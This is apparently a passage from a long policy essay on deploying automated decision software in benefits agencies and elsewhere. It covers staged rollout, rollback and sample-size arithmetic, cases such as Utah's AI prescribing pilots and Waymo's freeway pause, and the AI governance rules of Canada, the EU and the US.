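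Economists have few measurements of how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much help in estimating option value for a benefits office. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theoretical case for holding back applies widely but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

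An agency can calculate accurately and still be misled if it leaves out other people's losses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. If the benefits agency bears a third of the loss from a bad system, it will count that loss as 5 instead of 15. Irreversible automation will then seem worth 7.5, so the agency will choose it over waiting, even though it is worth only 4.5 to the agency and claimants together.

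## Deploying in stages and keeping a way back

A pilot can save an agency from a bad system only if the agency finds the fault while it can still withdraw easily. Staged deployment means introducing a system in steps, and taking each step only if the evidence from the last one supports it. Rollback means returning to the previous arrangement after deployment has begun. An agency that plans for both decides beforehand which results would let it expand the system, which would make it roll the system back, and who would do the work after a rollback.

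### From silent running to end-to-end operation

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and wants software to decide most of them. It can begin by running the software silently, which means that caseworkers decide every claim as usual while the software also decides each one, but nobody acts on its answers. Unlike a test on closed files, this shows whether the software works on current claims and live data. If the software and the caseworkers disagree on 400 claims, the caseworkers will be wrong on some of them, so experienced reviewers should judge each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software. They should also check some claims on which the two agree, since both can be wrong. Silent running can't show how claimants respond to the software's decisions, because they don't receive them.

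The agency can then show caseworkers the answers as advice and learn how the advice changes their decisions. It might withhold the advice on a random tenth of claims and compare accuracy. Or it might plant a few wrong answers and count how many the caseworkers catch, with a second check before any decision goes out.

Next, the software's decisions take effect for a small share of claims, such as 2%. The agency should pick these at random from all the claims it wants to automate. If staff pick easy ones, the error rate will look lower than it would across all those claims. At first, a caseworker might approve each decision before it is released, and later review decisions after release. The agency can now see whether people understand the letters, appeal and get their money.

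Expanding the software to 10% of claims, and then to 30% or more, tests everything around it, including the appeals team, the phone lines and connected programs. Robodebt skipped this stage when it went straight from a limited release to the whole country. Once the software handles claims end to end, the agency learns about errors only from complaints and from whatever audits and comparisons it keeps paying for.

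| Stage | What allows the next step | What triggers rollback | What fallback must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software makes no more serious errors than caseworkers do | Nothing to reverse, but mishandled data should end the test | The whole existing service |
| Advice only | Decisions are at least as accurate with advice as without it | Caseworkers miss too many planted errors | Caseworkers who can decide without advice the same day |
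| Small live share | Errors, appeals and unanswered letters stay below preset limits | One serious harm, or one claim the software should have passed to a person | Enough spare time among caseworkers to absorb the live share |
| Wider use | Appeals and phone queues stay manageable after each increase | Queues keep growing, or errors in any group of claimants pass the limit | Staff who can take back the latest increase at once and the rest by a set date |
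| End-to-end operation | No further step, but the agency renews its permission every year | An audit, comparison or drill gives a bad result | A practised reserve large enough for urgent claims |

The agency has to set the limits before it sees the results, or managers who have promised savings will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### How many cases reveal an error

If an error affects a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one is

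1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a 2% error, n must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.98, or 149 cases. Rarer errors need far more:

| Error rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 cases | Chance of seeing one in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 29,956 |

When reviewers find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 500 cases without an error, that limit is 0.6%, so at 10,000 claims a month the agency could still be making up to 720 wrong decisions a year.

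These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60% of errors, they need 249 cases instead of 149 to find an error that affects 2% of cases. The agency can do better by choosing some of its test cases deliberately. Suppose the software misreads the rule for self-employed people, who make up 1% of claimants, and gets all their claims wrong. A random sample needs 299 claims for a 95% chance of including one of theirs, but a reviewer who chooses to check one self-employed person's claim will see the error.

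The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) expanded its automation of survivors' claims from 2020 without fixing its defects, and it also expanded another project before it had good evidence. In December 2021, one office began using software that summarized blood pressure readings and medication records to help staff decide veterans' claims for high blood pressure. By January 2023, the department had added 56 other diagnostic codes and was processing automated claims in eight offices. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), from the VA's Office of Inspector General, found wrong decisions in 16 of the 60 blood pressure claims it examined. The summaries left out readings and drugs, but the wrong decisions came mainly from guidance that differed from the department's manual.

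The department's checks on the project were poor. Its internal reviewers reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient, and a contractor later found faults in every sheet it examined. The department's ordinary quality checks covered the decisions in only three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors. Even if 16 in 60 decisions are wrong, three randomly chosen decisions will all be right 39% of the time.

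### Comparison groups

Managers also need to know whether the new system is better than the old one. VA staff could not tell whether automation had sped up the blood pressure claims, because the department might have given those claims priority.

In a randomised rollout, the agency assigns claims or offices to the software by lot, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Measuring a difference takes more cases than spotting an error. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, an agency that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

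n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. To tell an 8% error rate from a 5% one, reviewers have to check about 1,060 claims per group. To tell 5% from 4%, they need about 6,700.

An agency that assigns whole offices needs even more claims, because claims in the same office tend to be similar. The number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per office and r measures how similar they are. With 100 claims per office and an r of 0.02, the agency needs almost three times as many.

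A stepped-wedge rollout suits an agency that plans to give every office the software. Suppose it has 12 offices, all starting without the software. Every two months, three more offices, chosen at random, switch to it, so all 12 have it after eight months. Until the last group switches, analysts can compare offices with and without the software in the same month, and each office with its own earlier results. Analysts must allow for changes over time, since a recession or a new benefit rule could otherwise look like an effect of the software.

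This design gives no lasting comparison, because every office has switched by the end. The agency can keep a permanent comparison group by sending a small random share of claims to caseworkers for as long as it uses the software. This takes staff time, and some claimants will wait longer or get a worse decision than they would have with the software. But the agency can see whether the software's advantage shrinks over the years. It also gets records that the software's decisions have not selected, and its caseworkers stay in practice.

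### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah allows companies to test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. Its first medical pilots let software renew prescriptions that a doctor had written. In October 2026, the state then allowed Nolla Health's software to write initial prescriptions for acne, at prices starting at US$4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The software can choose only from preapproved creams and similar skin treatments, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

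ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule, in which two physicians must approve each early prescription, followed by weekly reviews and eventually monthly samples of at least 10%. To leave the approval stage, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions that require it to hand the patient to a person.

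The approval stage should expose common mistakes. Physicians who review 100 prescriptions, one per patient, have an 87% chance of seeing an error that affects 2% of patients, but only about a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one patient in 1,000. If they review only a 10% sample, the software would write about 30,000 prescriptions before they had a 95% chance of seeing the rarer error. Patients' complaints may reveal it sooner, though a patient who gets an ineffective cream may just stop using it.

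The 95% threshold is lenient, since it allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases and Nolla said clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. It seems reasonable for acne creams, because the wrong choice rarely does lasting damage and the state allows no missed hard stops, but it would be much too low for heart medicines.

Legion, a company whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, has to meet a higher standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which allows four disagreements, and then in more than 99% of the next 1,000. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing the 250-case test, while software with a true rate of 1% would have an 11% chance of failing it by bad luck. Software with a 3% rate would almost never pass the 1,000-case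 test, so the two tests together are much better at catching it.

Utah has also corrected a weakness in the earliest pilot, run by Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Doctronic could at first leave the approval stage after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per drug on average. It now needs 250 in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the state must still approve the move.

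About three months into Doctronic's pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* leaves most measures of benefit to later phases. Checking safety first is sensible with patients, but the state should not let a system advance indefinitely just because it has done no harm. A few users' reports of convenience cannot settle whether the software helps. Comparing its users with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way would be more informative.

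Utah has defined its rollback in advance. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the software then stops acting alone while physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A handful of physicians can do this for a few hundred patients, but a company with thousands of prescriptions a week would need many more physicians on call, or it would have to stop taking patients.

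### Waymo's retreat from freeways

An institution can also withdraw part of a service and keep the rest running. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, from the state's freeways. Three of the taxis had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although the order applied only in California. Its taxis kept running on city streets.

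The pause was comparatively easy because freeway driving was a separate part of the service and passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead. Waymo had introduced freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*). In effect, Waymo returned to an earlier stage of deployment, where it could keep learning without exposing passengers to the fault.

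But this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. After similar incidents in May, the DMV imposed a restriction and Waymo took corrective steps, yet its cars drove into construction zones again. Whatever test the company had to pass before returning to freeways was too weak.

Waymo's overall safety record could not have served as that test. Sataua reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. Construction closures account for so few of those miles that the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the average. The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars mishandle fewer than one closure in 1,000,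 it would need to see them handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Waymo would probably have to stage most of these on a test track or in a simulator, and they might not closely resemble real roadworks.

### What small stages cannot show

Some effects appear only at scale. Suppose that in a pilot, software decides 10% of claims and its decisions lead to ten appeals a week, well within the 40 that the appeals team can handle. If the software then decides every claim at the same error rate, there will be 100 appeals a week and the backlog will grow by 60 each week. The agency can calculate this effect from the pilot's results, but it may not anticipate others, such as advice charities turning away new clients because too many people need help with the same form.

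Staff also lose skill too slowly for a pilot to measure, especially if they still decide 90% of claims. An agency can track the loss only by testing their unaided decisions every year after the pilot ends.

People also take time to adapt to a system. Few will bother to learn how to get the answer they want from software that serves 500 patients, but once it serves 50,000, somebody will post the right answers online. An institution can get an early warning by paying outsiders to attack the system, a practice called red teaming, though they will find only the tricks they think of. Outsiders who attacked Doctronic's software found potential weaknesses, but Utah judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

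The pilot can also affect its own comparison group. Suppose caseworkers used to take 20 days to decide a claim. Software now decides some claims in five days, but the same caseworkers handle appeals against its decisions, so their own claims take 22 days. Comparing the two groups suggests that the software saves 17 days per claim, but its claims are only 15 days faster than before, and the caseworkers' claims are two days slower. The shared crime records in the Los Angeles policing trial probably caused a similar problem.

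Assigning whole towns or offices to the software reduces this problem but requires more claims. An agency can also vary the share of claims it automates, for example 10% in some randomly chosen towns, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. If the claims caseworkers still handle take longer in towns with more automation, the software is probably affecting those claims. This design gives better evidence about full-scale use than a single small pilot, but it exposes more people to a system that may be bad.

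### A usable way back

Because these effects do not show up in small stages, the agency needs to be able to return to its earlier process long after the pilot has ended. That requires people who can do the work, data they can use, a contract that allows the change, a known time for restoring the process, and somebody with the authority to order it.

The agency in this example gets about 500 claims per working day. If 30% of them are urgent and a caseworker decides ten a day, a reserve of 15 caseworkers can keep up with the urgent claims. The other 350 a day would wait, leaving a backlog of 3,500 after ten working days. The agency should decide before an emergency whether a backlog that size is tolerable, which depends on the benefit.

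Nuclear regulators offer a model for keeping such a reserve's skills current. As Gan and Gan describe, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and all operators take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days.

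If the agency's 15 reserve caseworkers each spent seven days a quarter deciding claims unaided, they would handle about 1,050 claims, or 3.5% of the total. A permanent comparison group of that size would therefore give them all the practice, and reviewers could use it to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 5% within about a quarter. This would take the time of fewer than two full-time caseworkers, plus the reviewers' time. The schedule adapts a rule for reactors, so the agency would still have to test whether seven days is enough for office work.

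There is more evidence for practice than for the other preparations. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying better than total experience, and research in which simulations taught specific medical skills better than traditional training. Neither study tested a reserve in an office. In Gan and Gan's model, which gives a rough idea of cost, an organisation with a very good automated checker would pay about 15% more than its cheapest plan to make sure people could always find half the errors when the checker failed. An organisation with a poorer checker would pay nothing extra, because its cheapest plan would already keep that much skill.

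The reserve could also flag work more readily during an emergency. In the same model, people who have lost most of their skill find 50.6% of errors if they wrongly flag 20% of good work, more than double the share they find when they wrongly flag 5%. This needs no extra training, but it delays many good claims.

The caseworkers also need the data. For every decision, the agency should keep the claim, the evidence, the outcome and the version of the rules or model that produced it, in a format that people and other programs can read without the supplier's software. With these records, it can find everyone affected by a fault and reopen their cases without reconstructing old files, as Dutch officials had to. Storage is cheap, but the agency should occasionally check that another program can load a full copy, and it has to protect that copy from theft.

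A contract should secure the code, the data and help with the handover, let the agency leave early, and cap the price of any extension. Suppliers will probably charge for these terms, and nobody can say how much they save on average, because the evidence for them comes from individual disputes like the Post Office's.

An expiry date is a protection that is easier to provide. Nolla's agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lasts 12 months. State law allows at most two one-year extensions, and officials have to decide on each one. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason, after which the old rule applies again. Because the agreement expires, Utah has to find a reason to continue the pilot, rather than the energy to stop it. For an essential service, though, an expiry date is dangerous unless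 a fallback is ready, because the system might lapse with nothing to replace it.

A restoration time is a guess until somebody tests it. The agency could switch the software off for one office on an ordinary day, measure how long staff take to reach the required rate of deciding urgent claims, and later repeat the test without warning. It should also practise removing an update, since Knight Capital spread its fault by removing the wrong code. Amazon's engineers had to work out a restoration procedure during their outage, though that doesn't prove drills would have shortened the delay. Each drill takes staff time and makes some claimants wait, so the agency should begin with claims that can safely wait a day.

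Finally, the agency should name one person who can stop the system without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and holidays. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still approving every refill. That was a reasonable answer to the immediate risk, but the board has only an advisory role, and the state office that can cancel a pilot also has a duty to foster innovation, which gives it a reason to let pilots continue.

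Naming such a person takes almost no effort, but some of the stops will turn out to be unnecessary. The agency can limit the disruption by letting this person order a short pause without anyone else's approval and requiring a wider group to review it within a few days. It should not choose somebody whose bonus or budget depends on the savings.

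## Anticipatory governance of automated decisions

Someone with the authority to stop a system also needs to know when to stop it. Some effects take years to appear, and by then the staff who would have recognised them may have left. Anticipatory governance prepares institutions to notice and respond to a technology's effects, and does so before anyone knows what those effects will be.

### Preparing without predicting

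David Guston, an American political scientist, developed anticipatory governance largely through work on nanotechnology. In *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2014), he defines it as a broad capacity in society to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". Institutions build this capacity by thinking through several plausible futures, which is called foresight, and by engaging the public. They also need what Guston calls integration, which brings social scientists and others into a project while its designers can still change it.

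Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, describe four related qualities. A benefits agency might apply them like this:

- Anticipation: staff ask what else could happen if the software works as planned, as well as what could go wrong.
- Inclusion: claimants and caseworkers help decide which problem the software should solve.
- Reflexivity: managers examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that fewer claims mean less need.
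- Responsiveness: the agency can change or drop the project because of what it learns.

Inclusion matters early because the choice of problem can determine who gets help. Santa Clara County in California has a tool that predicts which homeless people will make heavy use of costly public services in the next year, so that they can get housing first. Levy and colleagues point out that this approach could neglect young people who cost little now but may suffer more, and cost more, later. Predicting next year's costs more accurately would not fix that, but people who work with homeless teenagers might have raised the concern before anyone built the tool.

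Anticipatory governance involves preparing for forecasts to be wrong as well as making them. Suppose an agency forecasts that appeals will rise by 20% after it automates, and hires staff to match. If appeals double, it has too few staff and no plan for getting more. An agency that practised anticipatory governance might make the same forecast, but it would also count appeals every week and arrange in advance to borrow staff if appeals rose by more than 20%.

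Forecasts are especially unreliable when people and software react to each other. Matias and Wright (2022) argue in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody can yet reliably predict or assess such effects. For example, in 2012 Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Its promoters adapted and gained popularity, so a change meant to protect young users made the platform more dangerous for them. Researchers have since built better simulations of feedback, but an agency still has to check whether its own claimants behave like the simulated ones.

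Stilgoe and colleagues developed their framework partly through a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The researchers planned to spray water from a balloon tethered a kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day release reflective particles. The funders required a review by an independent panel before they would permit the test, and then postponed it. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The process gave people time to raise objections that mattered. But nobody depended on the test, so the case is weak evidence that the same approach could stop software that pays people's rent.

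### Objections from Genus, Stirling and Nordmann

Genus and Stirling argue in their article on Collingridge that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, and Genus and Stirling think this requires more attention to power. A supplier with a long contract may listen at every public meeting and still change nothing. Genus and Stirling therefore want innovators to be accountable to outsiders, which is more demanding than asking them to behave responsibly.

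Defenders of the framework can reply that responsiveness is one of its four qualities, so a consultation that cannot change anything fails the framework's own standard. This reply doesn't address the criticism of how the framework is used in practice. Holding a workshop is much easier than giving its participants power over a contract, and an agency that only holds the workshop can still truthfully report that it held one.

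In a 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised speculative arguments that move from "if" a technology becomes possible to what "then" demands our attention now. He argued that people soon forget the "if" and debate an imagined future as though it were on its way. He thought this wasted scarce ethical attention on remote possibilities when it was needed for present problems.

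Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave researchers with little guidance about where their work might lead. She thought attention should go to the questions that matter most, some of which concern the future. Guston's definition supports a different reply, that an institution can build the capacity to respond without believing in any particular scenario. He claims only that anticipatory governance can help, and accepts in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* that it may not be a complete solution.

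Nordmann's objection is useful for setting priorities. A benefits agency should not hold seminars on artificial superintelligence while its lawyers' warnings go unread. But the objection is much weaker against questions about appeals, lost skills or distorted records, because other institutions have already had these problems.

### Can the rules stop a system already in use?

Several governments have written parts of anticipatory governance into rules. Many of these rules apply before a system is launched. Using them to stop or change a system that people already depend on would be harder.

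Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since 2019, and systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 must comply with it. Federal departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The score puts each system at one of four levels, which the directive describes partly by how reversible the effects are. Effects at Level I are usually brief and reversible, while those at Level IV are irreversible and perpetual. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a plan for continuing if the software becomes unavailable.

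A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions has its risk score reduced by 15%. For example, a benefits system that scores 58% of the maximum would be at Level III, but the reduction brings its score to 49.3%, which is Level II. The software may then make the final decision by itself, and a continuity plan is no longer compulsory. Good precautions do reduce risk, but they are a poor reason to stop requiring a fallback.

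The directive requires departments to monitor results and offer people a way to challenge decisions. It does not define how bad the results must be before a department has to switch the software off. The published assessments contain the departments' answers, but they cannot show whether those answers were right or whether anybody got a better decision.

The European Union's AI Act provides stronger powers. Its high-risk category includes AI that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it, and organisations using it must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The Act also addresses feedback loops directly, requiring developers of high-risk systems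 that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. That wording may not cover a model that stays fixed between yearly retrainings.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late, as the law firm Cooley explains, and in July the EU postponed the duties. Those for systems that decide on benefits, jobs or credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

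Systems already in use get more time. If a bank's software is in service before the duties start, the duties will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when it needs improving. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The original Act of the European Union (2024) already contained this date, although Cooley lists it as an extension. A benefits agency that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply, and by then its caseworkers may be out of practice at making the decisions themselves.

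The European Union amending regulation that introduced the postponement also clarifies how bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system. An equality regulator could use these documents to check an agency's account of its own software.

The United States has the most direct rule about when to stop using AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the president's budget director, gave federal agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, whether or not a person oversees it. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a chance to appeal. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use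 that lacks them.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to confirm each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. But the second ground becomes easier to claim as an agency grows more dependent on its software. An agency that has left itself without a working fallback could argue that it cannot stop an unsafe system.

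Australia has reformed the institutions around automated decisions. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit it. The government accepted this in principle in 2023 and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. Parliament replaced the tribunal that had set aside individual Robodebt debts without publishing its first-level decisions. The new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. Such a requirement could have exposed the pattern in Robodebt years earlier. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make, or largely make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

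| Rule | Can it stop or change a system in use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | It requires monitoring and recourse, but sets no result that forces a shutdown | Departments score their own systems |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through suspension by the user or an order from an authority | Many existing systems have until 2030 or are exempt unless their design changes |
| US budget office memo | Yes, agencies must discontinue high-impact AI without the safeguards | Agencies classify their own systems and can grant themselves waivers |
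| Australian reforms | Indirectly, by making legal errors and the use of automation more visible | Disclosure does not oblige an agency to stop |

The American and European rules also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The American memo excludes "robotic process automation", in which a program carries out steps that people have specified, as the one in Trelleborg does. Neither set of rules would have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive covers such software, and Australia's disclosure rule should too, since it applies to any computer program. A definition based on what the software decides is better for this purpose, because a wrongful refusal harms the claimant however the program works.

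### What American agencies did at the deadline

The American deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The rule seems to have taken some AI out of service, although nobody has shown that these were the most harmful uses.

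Other agencies exempted systems by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the agencies made these changes on their own authority, and reclassifying a system takes much less work than fixing it.

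NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it was still developing monitoring procedures and had not completed an independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. Agencies rarely used waivers. The only one FedScoop found was for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

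This evidence is about adoption. A reader can tell from the inventory that an agency filled in every field, but not whether an appeal now takes two weeks or two years.

An agency can report compliance with the memo even when its automated decisions are defective. In the same month that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance, its inspector general found legal or procedural defects in nearly all of its automated decisions on survivors' claims. Both reports can be accurate, because the software behind those decisions applies written rules and so appears to fall outside the memo.

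The inspectors found the defects because they read 160 case files. Audits of this kind give much better evidence than inventories do, but auditors usually cannot order a change. According to Thomas, Congress's audit office has made 43 recommendations since 2021 on the disability programme at Veterans Affairs, and the department had carried out 28 by July 2026. The audit office also asked the department in 2023 to complete its list of AI uses, and the department did so in its 2025 inventory, although a complete list does not correct anyone's payment.

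### An impact assessment for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency with 10,000 claims a month wants a learned model to approve or refuse most of them. It will retrain the model every year on recent decisions. The American memo lists seven things its impact assessment must cover, and the agency might answer like this:

1. Purpose and benefit: the software will cut the average wait from 20 days to five.
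2. Data: the agency will train it on 200,000 past decisions by caseworkers.
3. Effects on privacy and civil rights: some groups of claimants may face more wrong refusals, so staff will compare error rates every month.
4. Reassessment: the agency will repeat the assessment every year and after any significant change.
5. Costs: software at £2 million a year will replace caseworkers who cost £5 million.
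6. Independent review: an official who did not work on the project will write comments.
7. Acceptance of risk: a named director will sign.

These items would catch several problems. An agency that answered the data question carefully would acknowledge that past refusals record what caseworkers decided, which may differ from what claimants were entitled to. The independent reviewer's comments must go to the person who signs, so a warning like the one Australian lawyers gave in 2014 would be harder to leave out. However, the reviewer works for the same agency and cannot veto the project.

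The assessment is much weaker on effects that develop through use:

| Feedback effect | Would the seven items catch it? | Question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Old bias passes into the model | Probably, under data | Which past refusals did nobody ever check? |
| Appeals overwhelm the staff | Only if someone works out the number at full scale | Who will handle appeals if they double? |
| The model learns from its own decisions | Probably not, because the data summary describes the records as they are now | Which of next year's records will exist only because of this year's decisions? |
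| Eligible people stop applying | No | How many eligible people apply in each area? |
| Caseworkers lose skill | No | How accurately can staff decide without the software? |
| Withdrawal becomes expensive | No, because the cost item covers direct costs and savings | What would it cost to go back after five years? |
| Other programs come to rely on the output | No | Who else uses these decisions, and for what? |

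A yearly reassessment can miss a slow drift. Say the model refuses 10% of claims at launch, and each yearly retraining raises this by half a percentage point. If the agency investigates only when a new version differs from the previous one by more than a point, it never investigates. After six years the model refuses 13% of claims, or 300 more a month than at launch. Comparing every version with the original would trigger an investigation in the third year, with no extra work.

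The usual error counts can fall while the harm grows. Suppose a town's residents submit 800 claims a month and the software wrongly refuses 4% of them, or 32. Then 200 eligible people hear about the refusals and stop applying. The software now wrongly refuses 4% of 600 claims, or 24. The monthly report shows a quarter fewer wrong refusals, while 200 people are going without money they are entitled to.

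The memo also requires monitoring that can detect "unforeseen circumstances", and a diligent agency could use this to cover everything in the table. But staff can monitor only what they have decided to measure. The required training has a similar gap. It teaches staff to interpret and act on the software's output, but they can do both well and still forget how to decide a claim themselves.

Canada's questionnaire would help in part, since it covers how long a decision's effects will last and whether they can be reversed. But these questions are about harm to claimants, and the answers would not show whether the department could still manage without the software.

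### Can a warning change anything?

An agency can find a problem and still do nothing about it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, proposes judging institutions by whether they can act on what they learn. Tran sets five conditions: institutions must recognise and keep relevant knowledge, pass it to one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorise corrections, and preserve a workable alternative.

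Two concepts connect these conditions to decisions. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of an error can reach a body with the power to correct it, and that this body must give a reasoned response that others can review. "Retained option value" means that the institution still has a practical alternative after committing itself. Tran uses the second term without quantifying it.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order staff to suspend a system, but more authority would not help because the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. A better fallback would not help the other hospital, where changing systems would be technically easy but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint.

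Australia's Robodebt scheme resembled the hospital that ignores complaints. The government could have stopped sending debt notices at any time, but officials kept warnings from the people who could have ordered a stop. The country's system of job-seeker penalties was closer to the hospital with no fallback, because the department's head could pause cancellations but had no lawful manual process to replace them.

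Tran's standard is also stricter than it first appears. The 2020 warning about incomplete decisions at Veterans Affairs reached an office that could act on it, but there seems to have been no one outside that office to review its decision to close the report.

An institution may change course without having learned anything. Tran notes that an agency may cancel a system because of a budget cut, and that keeping one after a proper review can be the right decision. To tell whether an institution has learned, researchers would have to follow particular complaints from the first report to the final correction. When judging whether an agency has real alternatives to a system, Tran gives more weight to a tested data transfer or a funded continuity plan than to a list of other suppliers or a contract clause that allows the agency to leave.

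Nobody has tested whether institutions that meet the five conditions make fewer or shorter mistakes. Tran derives the conditions from 72 publications chosen for their relevance. International statistics are little help in testing them. On an OECD index, for example, France scores 0.71 for its AI policy environment, well above the median of 0.44 for 38 countries, but the score does not show whether a French claimant's complaint has ever led to a change in software. Tran acknowledges that such figures leave correction and exit largely unmeasured.

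### What will people stop learning?

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, suggests also asking before deployment what people will stop learning if the system works. Most impact assessments focus on what happens if a system fails. Yao imagines AI that does every task perfectly, and argues that people would still need to choose its goals, give reasons for its decisions, challenge them and refuse to depend on it. People learn to do these things partly by doing the work the AI would take over.

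Yao's main example is the student essay, which no longer proves that a student can judge a source once AI can write the essay. The same reasoning applies to a caseworker's file. A well-written decision used to be evidence that somebody in the office understood the case, but software can now write the decision without anyone understanding the case.

Yao proposes recording the answer in a short "capacity impact statement" with five parts. For the benefits agency, it might contain the following:

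1. What changes, and for whom: caseworkers will stop deciding ordinary claims.
2. What the old work taught or showed: they learned to judge reasonable expenses and to notice when a file did not make sense.
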